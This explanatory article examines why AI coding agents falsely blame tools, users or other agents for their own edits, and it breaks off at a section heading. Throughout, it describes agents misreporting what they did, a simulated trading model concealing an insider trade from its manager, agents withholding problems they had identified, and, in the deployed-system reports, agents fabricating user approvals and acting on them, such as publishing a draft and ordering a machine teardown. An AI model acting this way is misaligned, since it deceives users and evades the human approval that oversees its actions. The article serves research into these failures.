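# When Language Models Blame Something Else for Their Own Actions

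## What false blame is, and how an agent knows what it has done

A language model is a program that takes in text and produces more text. When connected to tools, it becomes an agent that can edit files, run commands, read the results and continue working. Programmers give agents long tasks and afterwards ask them what they did. False blame occurs when an agent denies making a change it made and says that something or someone else made it. Few researchers have studied this error directly, and most of the relevant evidence comes from work on related behaviour.

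In a constructed example, a programmer asks an agent to stop a web service from dropping slow requests. The agent opens the settings file, changes a timeout from 30 seconds to 300, runs the tests and reports that they pass. An hour later the programmer notices the new number and asks where it came from. The agent answers that the code formatter changed it. A formatter is a program that tidies the layout of code, such as indentation and line breaks, and this machine doesn't have one. Even if it did, a formatter isn't meant to change a timeout, because that alters what the program does.

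The answer is clearly false, but the kind of falsehood depends on what information the agent had when it answered.

### The agent loop

The model inside an agent never touches a file. It produces text, and a program around it, the harness, does the rest. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes the cycle for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. For the timeout it runs like this:

1. The harness assembles an input from standing instructions, descriptions of the available tools and the programmer's request. Everything the model can read at this point is its context.
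2. The model produces a tool call, a structured request such as "in the settings file, replace 30 with 300".
3. The harness carries out the request. The file changes at this step, while the model is idle.
4. The harness appends the tool call and its result (a line confirming the edit) to the input and sends the whole of it to the model again.
5. The model produces another tool call, or a message to the programmer. A message without a tool call ends the turn.

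Codex resends the history with every request, so each request is self-contained. When the programmer's question arrives an hour later, the model receives it along with the old tool call, unless something has removed that call. The model knows about its edit because it can read this record. The edit has left no trace in the model itself. Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026) point out in *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* that a model's parameters (the numbers that training sets) typically stay fixed after deployment.

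Codex also carries forward encrypted items in the model's input, which a user can't inspect. Some hold the model's reasoning, the working text it produces before acting. Another, which appears after the harness has shortened a long conversation, preserves what Bolin calls the model's "latent understanding" of what went before.

The context also has to show who did what. *Self-Attribution Bias* (2026), a study of how models judge their own work, calls authorship explicit when the text states it ("you wrote this") and implicit when the position of a passage implies it, as when a patch appears in one of the model's own earlier turns. Either cue can be wrong, because whoever assembles the input controls it. The study uses this control to vary the apparent author independently of the real one.

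Harnesses also mislabel messages by accident. Anthropic lists a fix for one such bug in its coding agent, Claude Code. When a user typed messages while viewing a helper agent, the software hid them from that helper's transcript and misattributed them to the parent AI. Some labels are simply broad. Anthropic's *How the agent loop works* describes a toolkit that returns a command's output in a "UserMessage", the same type that carries text a person adds mid-task. So "user" in a transcript doesn't always mean a person, though a model can tell command output from human text by its content.

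### How the record goes missing

A model can read only a limited amount of text at once. When a session exceeds that limit, the harness replaces earlier parts with a summary, which is called compaction. *Context Compaction Theory* (Tirmazi, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) gives an example. A user asks Codex to fix an error in a Python file. The model reads the file, patches it and runs the tests, and the test output is so long that it triggers compaction. The model then still has its decision to make the fix, the test failures and even the user's original request only if the summary includes them.

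The full history usually remains in storage, but agents don't go back to it on every request because that would be slow and expensive. Tirmazi and colleagues calculate that summarising 800,000 tokens (words or parts of words) from scratch would cost $13 and take about 26 minutes for a single question. So the agent uses the summary in place of the history, and the next compaction summarises that summary.

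*KVMem* (2026) puts the resulting problem in one line. Write $C$ for compaction and $H_1$, $H_2$ for two histories. Then it can happen that

$$C(H_1) = C(H_2), \quad H_1 \neq H_2.$$

Suppose that in $H_1$ the agent changes the timeout, and in $H_2$ the programmer changes it by hand and the agent reads the file afterwards. Either could be summarized as "timeout is 300 seconds; tests pass". Even a careful, honest reader could not tell from that summary alone who made the change. *Beyond Compaction* (2026) adds that errors in a summary are not detectable from the compacted context alone, so a model working only from that context cannot notice that the summary omits who made the change.

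Compaction can lose a lot of information. Tirmazi and colleagues gave Anthropic's compaction service a set of 15,000 items and told it that the only later questions would be whether a given item was in the set. The answers were wrong about as often as guesses would be, and a control experiment traced the errors to the compaction step. "Did you edit this file?" is the same kind of question, but an ordinary session involves far fewer than 15,000 files, so the result is not an estimate of the error rate for edits.

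*Towards Reliable Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents* (Min, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examines what agents do after compaction. The researchers ran MiniMax-M3 in AppWorld, a set of simulated applications. At 590 compaction points, they restored the same state and let the agent continue, sometimes with the recent history intact and sometimes with the summary. With the summary, first actions ended in an error or a block about 11 percentage points more often. Exact repeats of earlier actions also rose, by about 3 percentage points at the first action and by more at the second. Agents can look up facts again in AppWorld, so lost facts can't be the whole explanation. The researchers argue that a summary can keep the facts and still leave the agent unsure of what it has completed. They didn't ask the agents who had done what. Repeating a finished step is a different failure from denying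 it, but both can start when an agent is unsure what it has done.

Better summaries would help somewhat. *NorthCUA Technical Report* (2026) describes a design for agents that operate a computer's screen and mouse. Its instructions for summarising separate the actions an agent issued, the effects it observed and any claims of completion still unresolved. For the timeout, such a summary would record the action, "replaced 30 with 300", separately from the observed effect, "the file contains 300". By contrast, Anthropic's sample instructions for developers call for a summary that preserves the paths of files "read or modified". A summary could follow them exactly and still list the settings file without showing whether the agent had read it or modified it.

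An agent can also lose the record of its actions without compaction. According to Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*, every new session starts with an empty conversation history unless the user resumes an old one, which brings back the record of past actions. Notes that the agent saved for itself do remain available in new sessions, but Chen and colleagues warn that stored experience can later carry more authority than it had when the agent wrote it down. For example, an agent might save a guess about a formatter and treat it as fact a week later. *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (2026), a study of agents facing false accusations about correct work, includes a scenario of this kind with no accuser. The agent has posted an accurate denial of a rumour, and its own session notes later include a doubt about whether the post came out "backwards". The scenario tests whether the agent then destroys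 the correct post.

The third way is delegation. An agent can start a subagent, a helper with its own context. In Anthropic's design, the parent agent receives the subagent's final report but not its tool calls. If the subagent raised the timeout and reported only that the tests pass, the parent never had a record of the change. Its denial would be consistent with everything in its context, but would still mislead a programmer who thinks of the parent and subagent as one agent.

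In all of these cases, the record is missing from the agent's context but may still be on disk. Claude Code writes each message, tool call and result to a local file. *You don't need long context* (2026) makes the general point that an agent can look up old history when it needs it, without keeping all of it in context. So an agent that has lost its record can often check what it did, or admit that it doesn't know.

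### What counts as false blame

An attribution is a statement about who or what performed an action. False blame is an attribution in which a model assigns its own action to another agent, tool, process or person. A model that changed a timeout and then says "I didn't change the timeout" is making a false denial, but it isn't falsely blaming anyone. "I can't tell who changed it" is neither a denial nor blame, and after compaction it may well be the best answer available.

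An agent may blame a tool that doesn't exist, like the formatter in the example. This claim is the easiest to refute, because a nonexistent program can't have changed anything. Blaming a tool that exists but did not run is much more plausible, and ruling it out requires checking the timing. If the agent blames the user ("you must have edited it by hand"), the user can check the claim against memory, though a tired user with many open files may simply believe it. The agent may also blame another agent, and then even the user may not know whether the claim is true. Anthropic explains that in Claude Code's agent teams, several sessions work side by side, each with a separate context.

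Blaming something else can still be reasonable. The programmer finisky points out in the blog post *Why Claude Code's Edit Tool Doesn't Mangle Your Files* that minutes can pass between an agent's reading a file and editing it, and that in the meantime the file may have been changed by the user, a parallel agent or a linter (a program that checks code and sometimes rewrites it). An agent that correctly reports such a change is doing its job. The blame is false here because the agent made this particular edit itself.

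The opposite error is false credit, in which a model claims an action it did not perform. The agent would be taking false credit if it said "I raised the timeout" when the programmer had typed 300, or if it reported tests that nobody ran.

An agent can also be wrong about whose idea it acted on. *XYEval* (2026), a study of agents that accept bad advice, sorts claims in an agent's reasoning by whether the agent presents an idea as its own or as the user's. Suppose the programmer had suggested 300 and the agent later called it "my plan". The agent would be wrong about where the idea came from, but it would still have made the edit. If the agent instead picked 300 unprompted and later said "as you asked", the error would give it an excuse. This would fall just outside false blame as defined here, because the agent admits the edit and misattributes only the decision.

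### Four kinds of falsehood, four versions of the example

Calling the formatter story a lie is a claim about the agent's internal state as well as its words. A lie is a statement that the speaker internally represents as false and makes in order to mislead. A confabulation is a false account that fills a gap, given without knowing it is false. The term comes from neurology, where it describes patients who sincerely recount events that never happened. An honest error follows reasonably from misleading input. A speaker may also assert something because it suits the occasion, and would have asserted it whether or not it was true. Unlike a confabulation, this kind of assertion doesn't require a gap, because the speaker may have the truth available and not use it.

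If the tool call that set 300 is still in the context when the agent blames the formatter, the transcript alone doesn't show why the agent gave a false account. No record is missing and nothing in the context is misleading, which suggests a lie or indifference to the truth. But the model may also have failed to use its own tool call and then invented an explanation. Tirmazi and colleagues cite earlier work which found that models use long inputs unevenly and do worse when the relevant passage is in the middle.

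Now suppose compaction has removed the record of the edit and left "timeout is 300 seconds". The formatter story looks like confabulation, because the model is filling a gap that the question exposed. The model can't be lying about the edit, since it has no information that its claim is false. The same sentence could still contain a lie about the formatter, if a list of installed programs earlier in the context shows that there isn't one.

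In another version, the agent can see a misleading notice. Claude Code adds a note to the conversation when a file that the model read earlier changes on disk, and *Claude Code Gets Smarter About File Changes It Couldn't Show You*, an undated secondhand article, describes a reminder for changes by "a user or a linter". Neither source reports that such a notice has ever been wrong. In a hypothetical case, the harness sends one after the agent's own edit, and compaction then removes the tool call but keeps the notice. An agent that answers "the user or a linter changed it" is making an honest error. An agent that answers "the formatter changed it" claims slightly more than its evidence supports. If the tool call is also still in context, either answer is harder to defend, because the agent had two conflicting records and reported only one.

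Finally, suppose the model writes in its reasoning that it raised the timeout itself, that the programmer sounds annoyed, and that the formatter would make a convenient explanation, and then blames the formatter in its answer. This is the clearest evidence of a lie that text can provide. Not finding such a passage is much weaker evidence that the model didn't lie, partly because users may never see the reasoning itself. Codex, for example, stores it as a readable summary alongside encrypted content.

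So the same false sentence can belong to any of the four kinds, and the label doesn't explain why models produce it.

### Cause, responsibility and blame

The formatter in the timeout example wasn't responsible because it didn't exist. In a variant of that example, the programmer's machine does have a formatter, and the build command starts it first. The agent runs the build, the formatter rewrites the indentation of the settings file, and the programmer asks who changed all those lines.

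"The formatter did" is now true but incomplete, because the agent's tool call started the build, which started the formatter. A complete answer is "I ran the build, and the build runs the formatter." "I had nothing to do with it" is false. An agent that mentions only the formatter hasn't committed false blame in the strict sense, since the formatter did rewrite the lines, but it may leave the programmer with much the same wrong impression.

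Whether the agent is responsible for the new indentation is a separate question. In *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning*, Yu, Kong and colleagues (2026) use psychological theories of attribution to distinguish causation, responsibility and blame. Responsibility requires more than a causal role. Blame requires responsibility and a judgement that the agent deserves moral criticism after any excuses and justifications have been considered. They list five factors that affect these judgements: whether the action was intentional, whether it was free of pressure, whether the agent knew or should have known the outcome, whether it could have prevented that outcome, and whether it had a duty to.

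One test case from Yu and colleagues has a general who orders a strike and lets a platoon leader choose between two abandoned buildings. The platoon leader knows that cleaners are working in one of them and orders the strike on that one. A soldier in the same chain of command also knows the cleaners are there. All three help cause the injuries, but they differ in what they know and how freely they act. Yu and colleagues use such stories to test how models judge other people, so their results don't show how a model judges itself. The distinctions still apply fairly easily to the build.

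The agent meant to run the build but may not have meant to reformat anything. If the programmer ordered that exact command, the programmer also helped cause the reformatting. If the agent had read the build script beforehand, it knew what would happen, and if it could have read the script but didn't, perhaps it should have known. An instruction to leave the settings file alone would have given it a duty to check the script. The agent's responsibility ranges from slight to considerable depending on these details, but in every case its running the build caused the reformatting.

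False blame is a false claim about what caused something, so identifying it doesn't require settling the contested question of whether a language model can deserve moral blame. In the timeout example, the agent's own tool call put 300 in the file, with no build script or other program in between, but the agent blamed something else.

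## Explanations for false blame and what each predicts

An agent that blames a missing formatter for its own edit may have lost the record of the edit, received a misleading cue from its harness, or mixed up who produced which text. It may be naming a cause that is often blamed in its training text, or giving the kind of answer that training rewarded. It may also have the truth available and conceal it. Choosing the wrong explanation leads to the wrong repair. Chen and colleagues warn that operators may retrain a model when they should have quarantined its stored memories, or blame a user's instruction when input from an untrusted tool caused the action.

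Psychologists and neurologists described similar errors in people decades before coding agents existed. Their findings partly fit language models.

### The record has left the context

Suppose compaction has reduced the session to "timeout is 300 seconds; tests pass". The programmer asks where the number came from, and the context doesn't contain the answer. "I can't tell" would be accurate, but the model can just as fluently say that a formatter set it.

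*From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (Shkolnikov, 2026) shows how readily models answer questions about a past that isn't in their context. Shkolnikov told two models, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B, to choose one of ten options secretly and reply only "DONE". The text up to that point was identical in every run, so no run could contain a choice that the others lacked. When he later asked which option they had chosen, the answers were spread over all ten. When he instead wrote a secret choice into the context, the models put about 99.9% of their answer probability on it. Unlike the choice in this game, an edit really happened, but after compaction the model has no more information about it than these models had about their choice.

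Patients with Korsakoff's syndrome, a memory disorder that follows severe thiamine deficiency, make a comparable error. Neurologists distinguish spontaneous confabulations from provoked ones, which come in reply to a question. Korsakoff's patients tend to produce provoked confabulations when they are asked about their own past and the right answer would be "I don't know".

Michael Gazzaniga's studies of split-brain patients show the same thing without amnesia. Surgeons had cut the nerve fibres joining the two halves of these patients' brains to treat epilepsy. In a case from Gazzaniga and Joseph LeDoux's *The Integrated Mind* (1978), the researchers showed a chicken claw to the left half of a patient's brain, which controlled speech, and a snow scene to the right half. The patient then picked related pictures. His right hand chose a chicken, and his left hand, controlled by the right half,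 chose a shovel. Asked why, he said that you need a shovel to clean out the chicken shed. The half that controlled speech had not seen the snow, so he made up a reason based on the chicken claw.

This resembles a parent agent explaining an edit that its subagent made. But an agent can often recover the missing information by reading a file, which the patient couldn't do. Compaction also changes only the text the model reads, not the model itself, so putting the tool call back immediately restores the missing information.

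A gap alone doesn't explain the formatter story. An agent could admit the gap, so something else must make the story more likely. Similarly, many people with amnesia say that they don't remember, so several theories of confabulation add a second fault, a failure to check a candidate memory before stating it.

### How much should an agent suspect the formatter?

An agent without a record can still reason about likely causes. Write $c$ for a possible cause and $e$ for the observed change from 30 to 300. Bayes' rule gives the probability of each cause:

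$$P(c \mid e) = \frac{P(c)\,P(e \mid c)}{\sum_k P(k)\,P(e \mid k)}.$$

The prior $P(c)$ is the probability of cause $c$ before anyone looks at what changed. The likelihood $P(e \mid c)$ is the probability that $c$ would produce this exact change. The numbers here are invented, and they suppose that this machine has a formatter that runs often, so the formatter gets the highest prior.

| Cause | Prior | Likelihood | Product | Posterior |
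|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent | 0.2 | 0.05 | 0.01 | about 0.40 |
| The programmer | 0.3 | 0.05 | 0.015 | about 0.60 |
| The formatter | 0.5 | 0.0001 | 0.00005 | about 0.002 |

The formatter has the highest prior probability, but its posterior is only 0.2% because formatters almost never change values. To become the most probable culprit, it would need a prior above about 99.7%, with the rest still split two to three between the agent and the programmer. If the change were a new indentation, with likelihoods of 0.5 for the formatter and 0.02 for each of the other two, the formatter's posterior would be about 96% and blaming it would be sensible.

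Lost memory therefore explains why the agent is uncertain whether it or the programmer made the edit, but it doesn't justify blaming a formatter for a changed value. The agent may even have reason to suspect itself. If the summary includes the programmer's request to stop the service from dropping slow requests, a longer timeout is what the agent would have chosen. Raising the likelihood of the edit, assuming the agent made it, from 0.05 to 0.25 and keeping the other numbers the same brings the posterior probability that the agent made it to about 0.77.

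The table also assumes that the missing record is not evidence about who made the edit. In an intact session that would be wrong. If the record of an edit by the agent would survive 99 times in 100, its absence cuts the agent's posterior probability that it made the edit from 0.40 to less than 0.01, so the agent can reasonably infer that it didn't. After compaction the same inference is a mistake, because the record would probably be missing whether or not the agent made the edit. An agent that doesn't allow for its own compaction will deny its edits with far too much confidence, though this still gives it no reason to blame the formatter in particular.

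### The harness supplies a misleading cue

The agent may also blame something else because its evidence is wrong. For example, a harness notice might attribute the agent's own edit to "the user or a linter", and the agent might believe it.

Choice blindness experiments put people in much this position. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, asked participants which of two faces they found more attractive, then showed them the chosen face and asked for reasons. *Memory impairment is not sufficient for choice blindness to occur* reports that participants saw 15 pairs, and that for three of them the researchers used a card trick to swap in the rejected face. Participants immediately detected only 13% of the swaps. They still had not detected 70% after the experiment, according to *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness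 in Adolescents and Children*, and some had justified their choice with features that only the rejected face had.

*Sad Facial Expressions Increase Choice Blindness* describes comparisons between the reasons people gave for their real choices and for swapped ones. These found no significant difference in certainty, specificity, emotion or complexity. So the confidence and detail of an agent's account are poor evidence that it is true.

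In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) ran the experiment on people and language models. Fifty people compared pairs of AI answers, and on four trials each, the page asking for their reasons showed the answer they had rejected in place of the one they had chosen. They missed 91% of the swaps. Wu tested fifteen models with a false statement instead of a swapped page. After a model chose response B and gave its reasons, Wu thanked it in the next message for preferring A. Nine models accepted the false statement in at most 1.5% of trials, and the other six in 4% to 33%.

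Wu then repeated the test with the first answer cut to a bare label, which kept the choice in the context but removed the reasoning. DeepSeek-R1's acceptance rose from 1.5% to 51.7%. Wu concludes that detection relies on shallow text matching, but this describes only some of the models. Four of the fifteen got significantly worse, while six stayed near-perfect. Still, the result suggests that a tool call may protect an agent less well without its reasoning attached. None of these models had edited a file, so this is evidence about a related behaviour.

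The effect of a false claim also depends on where it enters the session. In *You're Right, Let Me Fix It*, when a false accusation was in the project's standing context, agents accepted it and made a destructive edit in 39.7% of runs. Claims planted in what looked like the agent's own history had comparatively little effect.

The analogy with people has limits. The participants had to rely on memory, whereas most of the models could reread their own answer. Also, *Restoring sight in choice blindness* (Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues, 2025) reports evidence from pupil measurements and behaviour that some people notice a swap without mentioning it. If that is right, some participants who seemed to miss the swap had detected it, and researchers testing an agent could likewise mistake its silence for a failure to notice.

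### The model confuses who produced which text

A model may assign the action to the wrong party even when the tool call and the correct labels are in the context. It receives the whole conversation as one sequence, with markers showing where each speaker begins. To answer correctly, it has to find the edit and connect it to the right marker, possibly among many passages about the user, the formatter and other files. Measuring how models represent speakers can test whether this connection fails.

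Marcia Johnson, Shahin Hashtroudi and Stephen Lindsay describe the human counterpart in *Source Monitoring* (1993). They argue that people infer where a memory came from using qualities such as sensory detail or a recollection of mental effort, because the memory has no label stating its source, and that they make more mistakes when two sources are alike.

In one of Johnson's earlier experiments, published with Carol Raye and others in 1981, participants produced some words themselves and received others from another source. Later they saw these words mixed with new ones and had to say where the old ones came from. When they mistook a new word for an old one, they tended to credit it to the other source. Johnson's group called this the "it had to be you" effect. People expect to remember the effort of producing something, so if they don't, it seems to have come from someone else. The agent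 that takes a missing record as proof that it didn't act makes a similar inference.

Unlike human memory, a transcript labels who took each action, so an agent that blames something else despite having its complete history is misreading evidence that a person would never have had. After compaction, the agent is more like a person relying on memory, because the summary may have lost those labels.

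The available experiment on agents is weak evidence for confusion, and it tests the other direction, so it isn't evidence that agents disown their edits. In *XYEval*, researchers at Google DeepMind added bad suggestions to real software bug reports. Agents then described the suggestions as their own ideas more than twice as often as in control runs where nobody had made the suggestion. In one case, a user wrongly proposed cleaning the input to a login form, and the agent later reasoned, "Initially, I thought this was just a data cleaning problem". The researchers call this source confusion, but an agent that adopted the suggestion did, in a sense, think so, and its sentence doesn't deny that the user thought so first.

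Authorship labels affect what models do next. Kumaran and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind*, found that a model is more likely to keep its earlier answer when that answer is visible. This effect disappeared when they told the model that the answer came from a different model. It then changed its mind in 33.2% of cases with the answer visible and 31.3% with it hidden, a difference that was not significant. A model that mistakes its own edit for someone else's may therefore judge the edit differently.

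### Training text supplies the usual culprits

Programmers often trace a puzzling change to a formatter, a hook (a script that runs automatically at a set moment, such as when someone saves a version of the code) or a cache (a stored copy that can go out of date). They write these diagnoses in bug reports and forum answers, which language models learn from. A model asked why a file changed may name a formatter because formatters commonly appear in answers to that question, whether or not the machine has one.

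This explanation would account for the content of the story, which a lost record cannot explain. It would also show where the Bayesian calculation goes wrong, since the model relies on how often people blame formatters and neglects how rarely formatters change values. It is still a conjecture about training data. One test would be whether the tool the model blames depends on the programming language. If the explanation is right, an agent working in Python should blame a Python formatter even on a machine with no formatter installed.

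Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued in *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977) that people explain themselves in a similar way. They asked shoppers to choose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. As Wu recounts, people preferred the rightmost pair to the leftmost by almost four to one, but nobody mentioned position. Instead, they described differences in quality that didn't exist. Nisbett and Wilson proposed that people often report a plausible cause for such a choice, using the same general beliefs an onlooker would use. Hall, Johansson and colleagues complained in *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know* (2006) that no research programme had continued this work, and offered choice blindness as a way to do so.

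The proposal applies fairly well to language models, because their beliefs about plausible causes come largely from human writing. But the shoppers knew which stockings they had picked and were wrong only about why. An agent that blames a formatter for its own action is wrong about what it did. That error is more basic, and it can be settled by checking a log.

### Training rewards competence or agreement

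After a model learns to predict text, developers commonly train it further by having people or other models compare pairs of answers, then making the preferred kind more likely. If the judges can't check who edited a file, they may prefer "the formatter changed it" to "I can't tell". A model trained on such judgements could learn to give confident explanations that make its own work look sound, without any plan to deceive.

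Judges sometimes reward confident mistakes. One of Wu's participants chose an answer that correctly linked the name "morning star" to Venus. When shown the rejected answer, which called Lucifer a planet, the participant praised it as "specific and accurate".

The same training can also reward agreement with the user, which predicts a different response to accusations. If the programmer says "you broke the timeout", an agent trained to look competent would deny the edit, while one trained to agree would confess, even if it is innocent. Agreement leads to false blame only when the user suggests another culprit, as in "did the formatter do this?" Researchers who report that accusations increase or decrease false blame therefore need to say what the accusation suggested.

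The evidence for agreement is strong. Wu also told models, this time without misstating their choice, that the other response was better and that they should reconsider. The thirteen models with a valid version of this test gave in at a median rate of 91.4%, though many of them had corrected the calm false statement almost every time. Failing to find the earlier choice can't explain that difference. In *You're Right, Let Me Fix It*, fourteen models working in Claude Code accepted false accusations at rates from 3.5% for Claude Sonnet 5 to 68.7% for Qwen 3.5 9B. GPT-5.6 Sol accepted 41% in Claude Code and 55% in another harness, Hermes, so training isn't the only influence. The accusations were about faults that the models' work had supposedly caused, so these results are evidence about false confession and only indirectly about false blame.

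Agents may also recognise a problem and not mention it. *XYEval* includes simulated customer service conversations in which the customer proposes a useless remedy. Depending on the model, Gemini agents never told the customer about the problem in 23% to 34% of the conversations where they had identified it in their reasoning.

Self-serving attribution is the human habit of taking credit for success and blaming failure on something else. In an experiment by Thomas Johnson and colleagues (1964), students of educational psychology taught arithmetic to unseen pupils whose results the researchers had fixed in advance. The students tended to credit their own teaching when a weak pupil improved and to blame the pupil when the failures continued. Dale Miller and Michael Ross pointed out in *Self-Serving Biases in the Attribution of Causality* (1975) that people can do this without wanting to protect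 their self-esteem. People expect to succeed, so they connect success with their efforts and look elsewhere for the cause of failure.

Their caution applies even more to a model, because nobody has established that models have self-esteem to protect. If an agent takes credit for good edits and denies responsibility for bad ones, training may have rewarded that pattern, or the model may have copied it from human writing.

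### The model knows the truth and conceals it

If the model is concealing its own action, the formatter story is a lie. A false answer alone can't establish that, because a model can give one by chance. A model assigns probabilities to possible next words, and the software usually picks among them partly at random. Shkolnikov showed models a log and asked a yes-or-no question about it. In most cases the software's settings ruled out the false answer. Where they left it possible, about one answer in five was false, and false answers came out even when the model had given the true one a higher probability. An investigator can exclude such accidents by asking the same question many times from the same saved state.

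To test for concealment, Shkolnikov varied what the recipient of a report knew. A simulated trading system receives a secret tip about a merger, trades on it and then has to report to a manager, Amy, who in one version doesn't know about the tip and in the other already does, so a denial can't fool her. He kept the payoff neutral and measured how strongly each model favoured the false denial. The preference was stronger when Amy didn't know, by 33 percentage points for Gemma and 13 for Qwen.

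The differences behind these averages depended strongly on wording. They were 59 and 25 points with positively framed questions, but only 8 and 1 with negatively framed ones. It is also unclear where the strategy came from. Giving the models a goal and a motive to conceal had much less effect than spelling out the tactic, which raised the preference for concealment by a further 48 points for Gemma and 24 for Qwen. So the models' answers depended on whether a lie could work, but that doesn't establish that they had their own goal in lying.

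The same method would work for false blame. An experimenter could keep the tool call in the agent's context and, in half the runs, tell the agent that the programmer has already read the log. An agent that is concealing its own action should blame the formatter less often in those runs. A drop wouldn't prove concealment, because mentioning the log may prompt the agent to look at its own record. A control should therefore mention the log but say that the programmer hasn't read it.

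### Combinations and tests

Several of these explanations can apply to a single answer. Compaction removes the tool call, training text suggests a formatter, and preference training makes that suggestion more likely than "I can't tell". Together, these account for the timeout story without any concealment. Compaction can also strengthen a misleading notice by removing the tool call that contradicts it. An agent that conceals its edit needs a believable excuse, and it can blame one of the usual culprits. But an agent can't conceal a fact it has lost or attributed to somebody else, so concealment can't occur together with a lost record or speaker confusion about the same edit at the same moment.

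The cause of the false blame can also change during a conversation, because once the agent has blamed the formatter, that answer is part of its context. When Shkolnikov put a randomly selected choice into a model's history, the model's later preference followed that choice in about 99% of cases. Visible answers had a similar effect in the experiments by Kumaran and colleagues. An agent may therefore repeat its claim after the programmer pastes in the log, even if the claim began as an innocent guess. To keep earlier answers from influencing the results, each test should start from a copy of the session saved before the first false answer.

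The table starts from a case where a programmer accuses the agent of a harmful edit, and each column changes one condition. "Record restored" means the agent's context contains the tool call but no statement about what the programmer has seen. A fresh copy is the same model in a new context, with the same material presented as another agent's session, similar to a contrast in *Self-Attribution Bias*. The entries are predictions derived from the mechanisms.

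| Explanation | Record restored | Stakes rise | Action harmless | Fresh copy asked | No accusation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lost record | False blame mostly stops | Little change, unless the agent checks the log | Little change | Same uncertainty from the same summary | Little change |
| Misleading cue | Falls if the model trusts the tool call over the cue | Little change | Little change | Same error if the copy sees the cue | Little change |
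| Speaker confusion | May persist; clearer labels help | Little change | Little change; false credit also occurs | Falls if the new format names who acted | Little change |
| Usual culprits | Falls, because the record contradicts the guess | Little change | Depends on the type of edit, not the harm | Names the same culprits | Persists whenever someone asks for a cause |
| Reward for competence | May persist | Rises | Falls; false credit may replace it | Falls, since the copy's own work isn't in question | Falls |
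| Reward for agreement | May persist if the user names another culprit | Rises only if the user presses harder | Little change | Persists if the user names the same culprit | Falls, unless the question suggests a culprit |
| Concealment | Persists | Rises if misleading the user brings more benefit | Falls | Falls, unless the copy has a reason to protect the agent | May persist if the truth is still costly |

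## Reports from deployed systems

In *The worst bug I’ve seen so far in Claude Code* (2026), the programmer Gareth Dwyer recounts asking Claude Code in January 2026 to preview an article he was writing and name the five worst typos or errors in it. It found five bad ones, then wrote, "Those are all intentional actually, leave them as is. Please deploy," and published the draft with the typos. When Dwyer asked whether it had really just done that, it answered, "Ha, no that was your message!"

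Claude Code denied writing the instruction to publish the draft and attributed it to Dwyer, though it did not deny publishing the draft. This is false blame in the strict sense, but the disowned action was writing a message, so the case is only indirect evidence about false blame for edits. Dwyer knew what he had typed, but a less certain user might have believed that he had approved his own typos.

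Dwyer had been running his agents with permission prompts switched off since about June 2025, so nobody had to confirm the deployment. The damage was slight because the agent then fixed the errors and republished.

In Dwyer's second, milder case, Claude Code failed to finish a search for cheap flights and asked whether to rerun it for the missing routes. It then answered its own question, beginning "That's enough, thanks!" Writing as Dwyer, it picked out an $875 fare from Amsterdam to Johannesburg and promised that he would check the remaining routes by hand.

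In April, Dwyer (2026), in *Claude mixes up who said what*, added two cases from other people. A Reddit user's agent wrote "Tear down the H100 too" and then claimed that the user had given the order. An H100 is an expensive Nvidia chip for AI work, and tearing one down generally means shutting down or deleting the machine that contains it. A user called nathell shared a transcript in which Claude asked, "Shall I commit this progress?" and took its own question as the user's approval. (To commit is to save a version of the code.)

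Commenters had told Dwyer to give his agent less access. He replied that this missed the point, and he was right that limited access doesn't stop a model from mistaking its own words for the user's. The mistake can even weaken the limits, because an agent that must wait for a "yes" in the conversation could write the "yes" itself, mistake it for the user's, and proceed without approval.

### Did the harness or the model get the speaker wrong?

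Dwyer suspects that the harness, Claude Code, somehow labels the model's internal reasoning as a message from the user, and that the model sounds so sure because it relies on this label. If so, "That was your message" accurately reflects a wrong label. He saw the problem several times in one day, when the agent also seemed to be using more subagents and using them badly, and then not again for months. A faulty software update could produce that pattern, but Dwyer concedes that chance could too.

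Claude Code has had faults of this kind. The earlier bug that credited a user's typed messages to the parent AI confused the same two parties in the opposite direction. Anthropic's notes for version 2.1.207 list a fix for false warnings of prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in text an agent reads. Harmless updates from Claude Code's own software had triggered the warnings. Product faults can also look like a model behaving erratically. In spring 2026, Anthropic traced complaints that Claude Code had got worse to several product changes, each affecting different users at different times. At first, its staff couldn't reproduce the problems or easily tell the complaints from the usual variation in feedback. None of these faults is known to have caused Dwyer's cases.

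After Dwyer's April post reached the top of the forum Hacker News, several readers questioned his explanation. People had reported similar errors with other models and interfaces, including ChatGPT's website. If these are all the same error, a bug in Claude Code can't be the whole cause. But the reports are secondhand, and the errors could come from several different faults.

Readers also noticed that the errors tend to come late in a conversation, as it approaches the limit of what the model can read. This fits either explanation, since models use very long inputs less reliably, and long sessions also give a harness more chances to mislabel the history when compacting it.

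The harness explanation is also incomplete. A mislabelled message could explain why the model later attributed "Please deploy" to Dwyer, but a harness doesn't compose sentences like that, so the model almost certainly wrote it. The sentence plausibly came from ordinary text prediction. Models learn from conversations in which a person replies after the assistant asks a question or presents a list. The model is supposed to end its turn there with a marker that makes the harness wait. If it keeps writing, the most likely next words are the person's reply. The flight case fits this well because the invented reply came straight after a question. In nathell's case, the text was itself a question and doesn't sound like permission, so how it sounds can't explain why the model took it for the user's.

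The request that the harness sent to the model could show which of them made the error. If "Please deploy" appears there as a user message, the harness mislabeled it. If it appears in the model's own turn, the label was correct and the model misread it. Dwyer's screenshots show only what the program displayed, which may not match what it sent.

Anthropic has since changed one of these labels, on 8 July according to Classmethod's *Claude Code v2.1.204 to v2.1.205 Major Updates* (2026). Claude Code can run a task in the background and notify the model when it finishes, so the model may start work again although nobody has typed anything. These notifications now include a statement that no human input has occurred. Anthropic gives the purpose as "preventing fabricated in-transcript approvals from being acted on". This shows that Anthropic took invented approvals seriously enough to guard against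 them, but the release note doesn't give their cause or frequency. The change doesn't show which explanation is right either, because a clearer label would help both a model that misreads labels and one that receives wrong ones.

### Notices that a file has changed

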